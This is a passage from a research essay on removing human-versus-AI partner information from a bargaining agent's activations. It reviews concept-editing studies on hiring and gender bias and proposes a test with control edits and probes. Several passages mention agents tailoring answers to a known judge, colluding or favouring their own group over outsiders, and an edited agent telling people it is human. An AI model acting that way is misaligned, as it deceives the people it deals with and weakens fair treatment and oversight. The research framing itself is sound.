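Karvonen and Marks then applied an edit called affine concept editing. At each layer, they averaged the activations for each racial group over all tokens and took the difference, d. They divided each entry of d by that entry's standard deviation and scaled the result to length 1, which gave a direction u. The edit is

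v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where v is an activation and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u. Afterwards, every activation has the same component along u. They did the same for gender, at every token and every layer. The directions came from a separate set of scenarios written by a language model, so the résumés also tested whether the edit transferred to new text.

The table shows how many percentage points more often the models interviewed Black candidates than White ones, averaged over the four instructions. A negative number means they interviewed White candidates more often. In the realistic task, the employer was Meta. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

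| Model | Bare task | Realistic task | Realistic task with edit | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | −3.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | −1.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | −0.1 |

The edit nearly eliminated the gaps that remained after the instructions. It also worked fairly well when the only sign of race was membership of a college's alumni network. In that test, Mistral's gap fell from 7.6 points to 1.0 and Gemma-3 12B's from 7.6 to 2.1, though both remaining gaps favoured White candidates. This is encouraging for text cues, because the researchers had not fitted the directions to colleges.

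The averages somewhat understate the remaining gaps, because gaps in opposite directions cancel. After the edit, Mistral favoured White candidates by 3.2 points under one instruction and Black candidates by 1.8 under another. The largest remaining gap under any single instruction was 5.4 points, between men and women in Gemma-3 12B.

The edit also changed how selective some models were. Gemma-3 12B's overall interview rate in the realistic task rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain this one, because the rate rose even for Black candidates, whom the model had favoured (from 59% to 67%), as well as for White candidates (from 48% to 67%). A bargaining agent could similarly start treating human and AI partners equally while demanding less from both.

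Karvonen and Marks always used the edit together with an instruction, so we can't tell how well it works alone. They report no fresh probes, so it is unclear how much information about race survived. They also report no edits along random directions, which would show how much any edit of that size changes the decisions.

### Why a linear edit could be enough

Affine concept editing lacks even LEACE's linear guarantee. The two groups' averages differ along d, but the edit removes the component along u, which usually points in a different direction because of the division by the standard deviations. For example, if d is (1, 1) and the two entries have standard deviations of 1 and 2, the averages differ by (−0.2, 0.4) after the edit, so a linear probe could still detect the group.

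The hiring decisions still became fairer, probably because the models' later layers, whose weights stayed fixed, didn't use all the information that a probe could use. If race affected the answer mainly through the component along u, holding that component constant would remove most of the effect, even if other information about race remained. The task also helped, since leftover information has fewer ways to affect a yes-or-no answer than a choice among three demands.

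Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, offer some support for this explanation. They asked eight models to name the gender suggested by a sentence, found a gender direction, and removed each activation's component along it at one layer. Their bias score measures how strongly a model favours "female" or "male" answers, with 0 meaning no preference. The score fell in every model, and they report that it fell more where the component along the direction correlated more closely with the model's answers. But the correlation doesn't reliably predict the size of the fall. It was 0.98 in both Mistral-Nemo-12B and Llama-3.1-8B, yet the edit cut the score from 0.65 to 0.02 in Mistral and only to 0.32 in Llama.

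A model can also make fair decisions while still containing information that it could use under other conditions. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, tested Gemma-3 12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or White Americans. The model approved both groups at the same rate, although the difference between their average activations grew through almost all of its layers. Adding a scaled-up copy of that difference back at a sensitive middle layer reversed nearly all of the targeted decisions. Rewording the prompt or training fewer than 6,000 parameters could also bring back bias. The hiring study found a 10-point gap in the same model, so a test of partner type has to cover more than one kind of decision.

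### How partner type differs from race and gender

Hiding partner type can make the agent's choice worse, because partner type may help predict what the partner will demand. Race, by contrast, doesn't help predict which of two candidates with otherwise identical résumés would do the job better.

Developers have also worked to stop models from discriminating by race and gender. *LIBERTy* found that two models it had not fine-tuned, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o, were relatively insensitive to demographic changes in text, and suggests that safety training explains this. Models have probably had less of this training on partner type, so the effect of partner type before erasure could be larger or less consistent.

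Unlike a name on a résumé, which is fixed, a partner keeps writing, and what it writes may contradict its label. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) simulated users who stated their gender and then discussed hobbies or food stereotypically associated with another gender. All three models came to represent some users as having a gender other than the stated one. An agent might likewise start to treat a partner labelled "human" as an AI because the partner writes like one.

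The agent is itself an AI, so an edit that hides whether the partner is an AI might also affect how the agent represents itself. This problem does not arise in the hiring study.

### A proposed test

The following test of partner type is a proposal, and its numerical examples are illustrations rather than predictions.

The agent would play the Nash demand game for 10 units and could demand 3, 5 or 7. It should be an open-weight model, so that researchers can edit its activations. They can compute the probability of each demand by ruling out every other next token, as Tripathy and Buckmann did with "approve" and "deny". If the agent reasons before it answers, the test also needs a second version that samples many answers, because a small difference can grow as the agent writes.

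The first step is to find situations in which the unedited agent treats humans and AIs differently, because otherwise there is no difference for the eraser to remove. Some models may treat them the same. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, GPT-6 Astra split its points evenly in 590 of 592 replies after playing with the other agents. Three possible demands may also be too few to reveal a difference. Affonso found that when different models played each other, they demanded between 32% and 51% of the total, so an agent might almost never ask for 7. In that case, the researchers could allow every whole number from 1 to 9.

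The wording of the game should vary too. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), the larger models almost always cooperated when a game's options were called "Cooperate" and "Defect". Renaming the options "Circle" and "Square" led to mixed play in all four models. At least one version should be a realistic negotiation, with company names and a deadline, because this kind of detail exposed the bias in the hiring study.

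The test needs two sets of conversations:

1. **Label pairs.** Only the label changes within each pair. People should write the partner's messages in half of the transcripts and AIs in the other half, so that each label appears with both kinds of writing.
2. **Text cues only.** There is no label. People and several AI systems write messages of similar length from the same brief, such as "offer an even split and give one reason".

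The researchers should fit the erasers, train the probes and test the agent on separate conversations. For the second set, they should also reserve some human writers and at least one AI system for the final test.

### The edits to compare

| Condition | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| No edit | How differently the agent treats humans and AIs to begin with |
| Label deleted | Whether removing the words is enough |
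| INLP at one layer | Whether removing the directions that probes use changes demands |
| LEACE at one layer | Whether making the averages equal changes demands |
| Concept scrubbing | Whether repeating the edit at every layer does better |
| LEACE fitted to shuffled labels | Whether a similar edit unrelated to partner type has the same effect |
| Random directions, equal in number | Whether removing that many dimensions is enough by itself |

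Each eraser needs its own controls, which must remove the same number of directions as the eraser, at the same layers. The shuffled-label control is useful because it tends to remove directions along which activations vary a lot, whereas a random direction usually accounts for little of the variation.

Randomly swapping labels within pairs can make the shuffled control erase partner type. If the word "AI" adds the same vector d to every activation, the difference between the two groups' averages after the swaps will usually be a small multiple of d. LEACE removes that whole direction however small the difference is. Giving both members of a pair the same random label avoids this, because the word's effect then cancels out of the difference.

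The comparison should also include a method that doesn't edit the activations. The owner can run the agent twice, once with each label, and average the two probability distributions. The resulting demand can't depend on the label, but this takes twice the computation. To reduce text cues, another model could rewrite each message as a plain list of offers and refusals. If these steps work as well as LEACE, there is little reason to edit the activations.

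### Measuring decisions, information and ability

The main measure should compare the full distributions of demands. One suitable choice is the total variation distance:

TV = ½ Σ |P(demand | human) − P(demand | AI)|

The TV distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. In the earlier example with three logits, the agent asked both types of partner for 5 on average, yet the distance was 0.74. The researchers should calculate the distance within each situation before averaging, because gaps in opposite directions could otherwise cancel, as they partly did in the hiring study. They should also report average demands, since the TV distance doesn't show which type of partner gets the worse deal.

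A test with too few samples can miss a real gap, so a statistically non-significant result would not show that the agent is invariant. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* tests for equivalence instead, which requires the data to rule out any effect larger than a set limit, in that case 1 point out of 10. In the demand game, the limit might be a difference of 2 percentage points in how often the agent asks for 7. If the agent does so about half the time and there is no true gap, showing equivalence with 80% power would take roughly 11,000 independent sampled decisions for each type of partner. A limit of 5 percentage points would take about 1,700. Computing the probabilities directly removes the sampling noise, but the researchers still need many different transcripts.

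Newly trained linear and nonlinear probes should test the edited token and several later layers, both overall and within each kind of situation. They can't replace the behavioural test, because the agent's decisions can change while information about the partner's type remains. When Simai and colleagues steered Llama-2-7B by matching average activations, the model favoured words for the target gender in 81.4% of cases. New probes could still identify the original gender 93.8% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit.

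The change in behaviour after LEACE is also a poor measure of how much a model originally relied on a concept. On *LIBERTy*'s disease-detection data, estimates made this way had an average error of 0.65, versus 0.36 for the best method, which compared similar texts. The gap between label pairs in the unedited agent is a better baseline.

Finally, the researchers should check general ability with a test such as MMLU, and bargaining ability with questions about the last offer and games against fixed opponents. They should also compare the edited agent's average demand with the original's, because MMLU alone would not have revealed that Gemma-3 12B had become more lenient with everyone.

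### What the results could mean

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The unedited agent shows no gap | The test can't judge the erasers in this situation |
| All probes are at chance, the gap closes, and the control edits leave it open | Erasure worked for the tested cues |
| Only nonlinear probes succeed, and the gap closes | The agent isn't using what remains, at least in these situations |
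| Linear probes are at chance at the edited token, but the gap remains | The agent is using nonlinear information or reading another token |
| Scrubbing closes a gap that one-layer LEACE leaves open | Later layers had rebuilt or copied the distinction |
| The gap closes for labels but not for text cues | The eraser removed the effect of the words but not of the writing |
| The control edits close the gap just as well | The edits are damaging the agent's bargaining in general |
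| The gap reverses | The edit has overcorrected |

A success of the third kind would resemble the hiring result and might be good enough for an agent with a narrow job. But it would be fragile, because a new prompt or further training could lead the agent to use the remaining information.

### Responding to type and responding to play

An agent that responds the same way to humans and AIs that behave the same way may still make different demands of the two groups on average. Suppose it demands 7 from any partner that demanded 3 in the previous round, and 5 from everyone else. If 60% of AIs and 20% of humans demanded 3, it will demand an average of 6.2 from AIs and 5.4 from humans, even though its rule doesn't depend on partner type.

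So there are two kinds of invariance:

- **Given conduct:** P(demand | conduct, human) = P(demand | conduct, AI)
- **Overall:** P(demand | human) = P(demand | AI)

An owner who wants only to prevent prejudice should aim for an agent that treats humans and AIs the same when their conduct in the game, such as past demands and refusals, is the same. If humans and AIs tend to play differently, making the agent's decisions independent of partner type overall would require it to ignore useful information about how its partner plays, or to treat humans and AIs differently after the same move.

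*LIBERTy* similarly separates a concept from its consequences. In its data on job applications, gender affects an applicant's quality only through factors such as education and work experience. Changing gender while keeping experience fixed is therefore a different experiment from letting experience change as a result. Label pairs are like the first experiment because they keep the partner's conduct fixed.

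AI partners may well play differently from people. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) lists fifteen studies that compare language models with people in strategic games, all of which report a measurable difference. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) compares computer programs that describe how people and language models play, and the program for Gemini 2.5 Pro models its opponent in a more sophisticated way than the program for people. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) also predicts that language-model partners will behave very differently from human ones. In its experiment, 234 people played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas with either GPT-5.2 or another person, using the same software in both cases.

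But an agent that expects all AIs to behave alike will often be wrong, because AI systems also differ greatly from each other. In Affonso's Prisoner's Dilemmas, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time. People in earlier studies averaged about 37%. Some differences appear only at particular points in a game. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 of a ten-round game, then never in the last round.

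Once the agent has seen its partner play, the human-or-AI label may add little information. Suppose 60% of AIs and 20% of humans are soft players, who demand 3 in 80% of rounds, and all other partners demand 3 in 20% of rounds. The table shows the probability that a partner is soft if it has demanded 3 in every round so far.

| Rounds seen | Human | AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
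| 1 | 50% | 86% | 36 points |
| 2 | 80% | 96% | 16 points |
| 3 | 94% | 99% | 5 points |

The label stays useful if the partner's behavior is ambiguous. After one demand of 3 and one of a different amount, the probabilities return to 20% and 60%. Hiding partner type would therefore lower an agent's payoff most in one-round games and against erratic partners.

Language models seem able to respond to how a partner behaves. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that they detect a change in an opponent's strategy within a few rounds, although they adapt less well than people to changes in the environment. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, agents sometimes had to choose between a stingy member of their own group and a generous outsider. Eleven models sided with the generous outsider, while the four smallest sided with their group. A less capable agent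 may keep relying on a partner's label after it has better evidence.

The proposed test should therefore include scripted partners, each playing under both labels. A soft partner might always demand 3 and a firm one always 5. Suppose the unedited agent demands 7 from 70% of soft partners and 10% of firm ones when they are labeled "human", and the label "AI" raises both rates by 20 points. A good eraser would remove the 20-point label effect and leave the 60-point gap between soft and firm partners roughly intact. If both shrink, the eraser is also removing information about how partners play.

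In real conversations, the boundary between style and conduct is less clear. A threat is conduct and unusually heavy use of bullet points is style, but a very quick reply might be either. Before anyone fits an eraser, the owner has to decide which of these cues the agent may respond to.

### What erasure could cost

If the agent's beliefs about its partners are correct, hiding partner type can cost its owner money. In the opening example, an informed agent expects 5.6 units from an AI and 4.5 from a human. If both types are equally common and the agent has to treat them alike, it does best by asking everyone for 5 and earns 4.5. It then earns 1.1 units less per game with an AI, while the AI's expected payoff rises only from 2.4 to 2.9.

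In this example, the argument for erasure is based on fairness rather than efficiency. It is strong when the AI represents a person, but weaker when the AI partner's owner deliberately chose a yielding strategy. The calculation also depends on the agent's beliefs being correct. If they are just prejudice, equal treatment might earn the agent's owner more.

Hiding a partner's type can also prevent useful cooperation, such as a fair split between two copies of a model. But recognising a partner can cause harm too. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* describes models tailoring their answers to a known judge, and leaves open whether models should keep recognisable characteristics or become more uniform. The risk of favouritism or collusion may outweigh the lost cooperation for an agent that bargains with strangers, but probably not for a team of agents that share one goal.

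The risk to humans deserves more weight, because erasing the distinction could remove an agent's restraint towards humans along with its prejudice. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) divided 64 language-model agents into two arbitrary groups and had them share out points so that one recipient's gain was another's loss. The agents favoured their own group, but this favouritism disappeared when the researchers told them that the other group was entirely human. The researchers also report that it can persist when an agent is unsure whether the other party is human, which is close to the state that erasure would create.

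How much less restraint the agent shows humans after the edit may depend on where the eraser moves their activations. LEACE moves the human and AI averages to the overall average of the fitting data. If 90% of the partners in that data are AIs, the human average moves 90% of the way towards the AI average. The developer can then add a constant vector to move both averages to the original human average. The averages are still equal, so the linear guarantee still holds, but the agent should now tend to treat everyone as it used to treat humans. This changes the activations more and may make the agent needlessly patient with AIs, but that seems a less serious mistake than treating humans like AIs.

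Some differences in treatment are worth keeping. A person who accidentally types 3 instead of 5 should get a chance to correct it, and may need a slower explanation. The agent's owner can let it use partner type when writing messages and hide that information only when it chooses its demand. This requires a separate copy of the agent to choose the demand, because earlier messages and cached activations could otherwise reveal the partner type.

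The overlap in Metzgar's results means that erasure could damage the agent's understanding of minds, and this damage is harder to predict. Erasure might also weaken the agent's representation of itself as an AI, although no published study seems to have tested this. Researchers could check for both problems by asking the edited agent what other people believe and want, what it is, and whom it represents. Slightly worse answers about other people may be acceptable in a one-round game, but an agent that starts telling people it is human should not be used to bargain with them.
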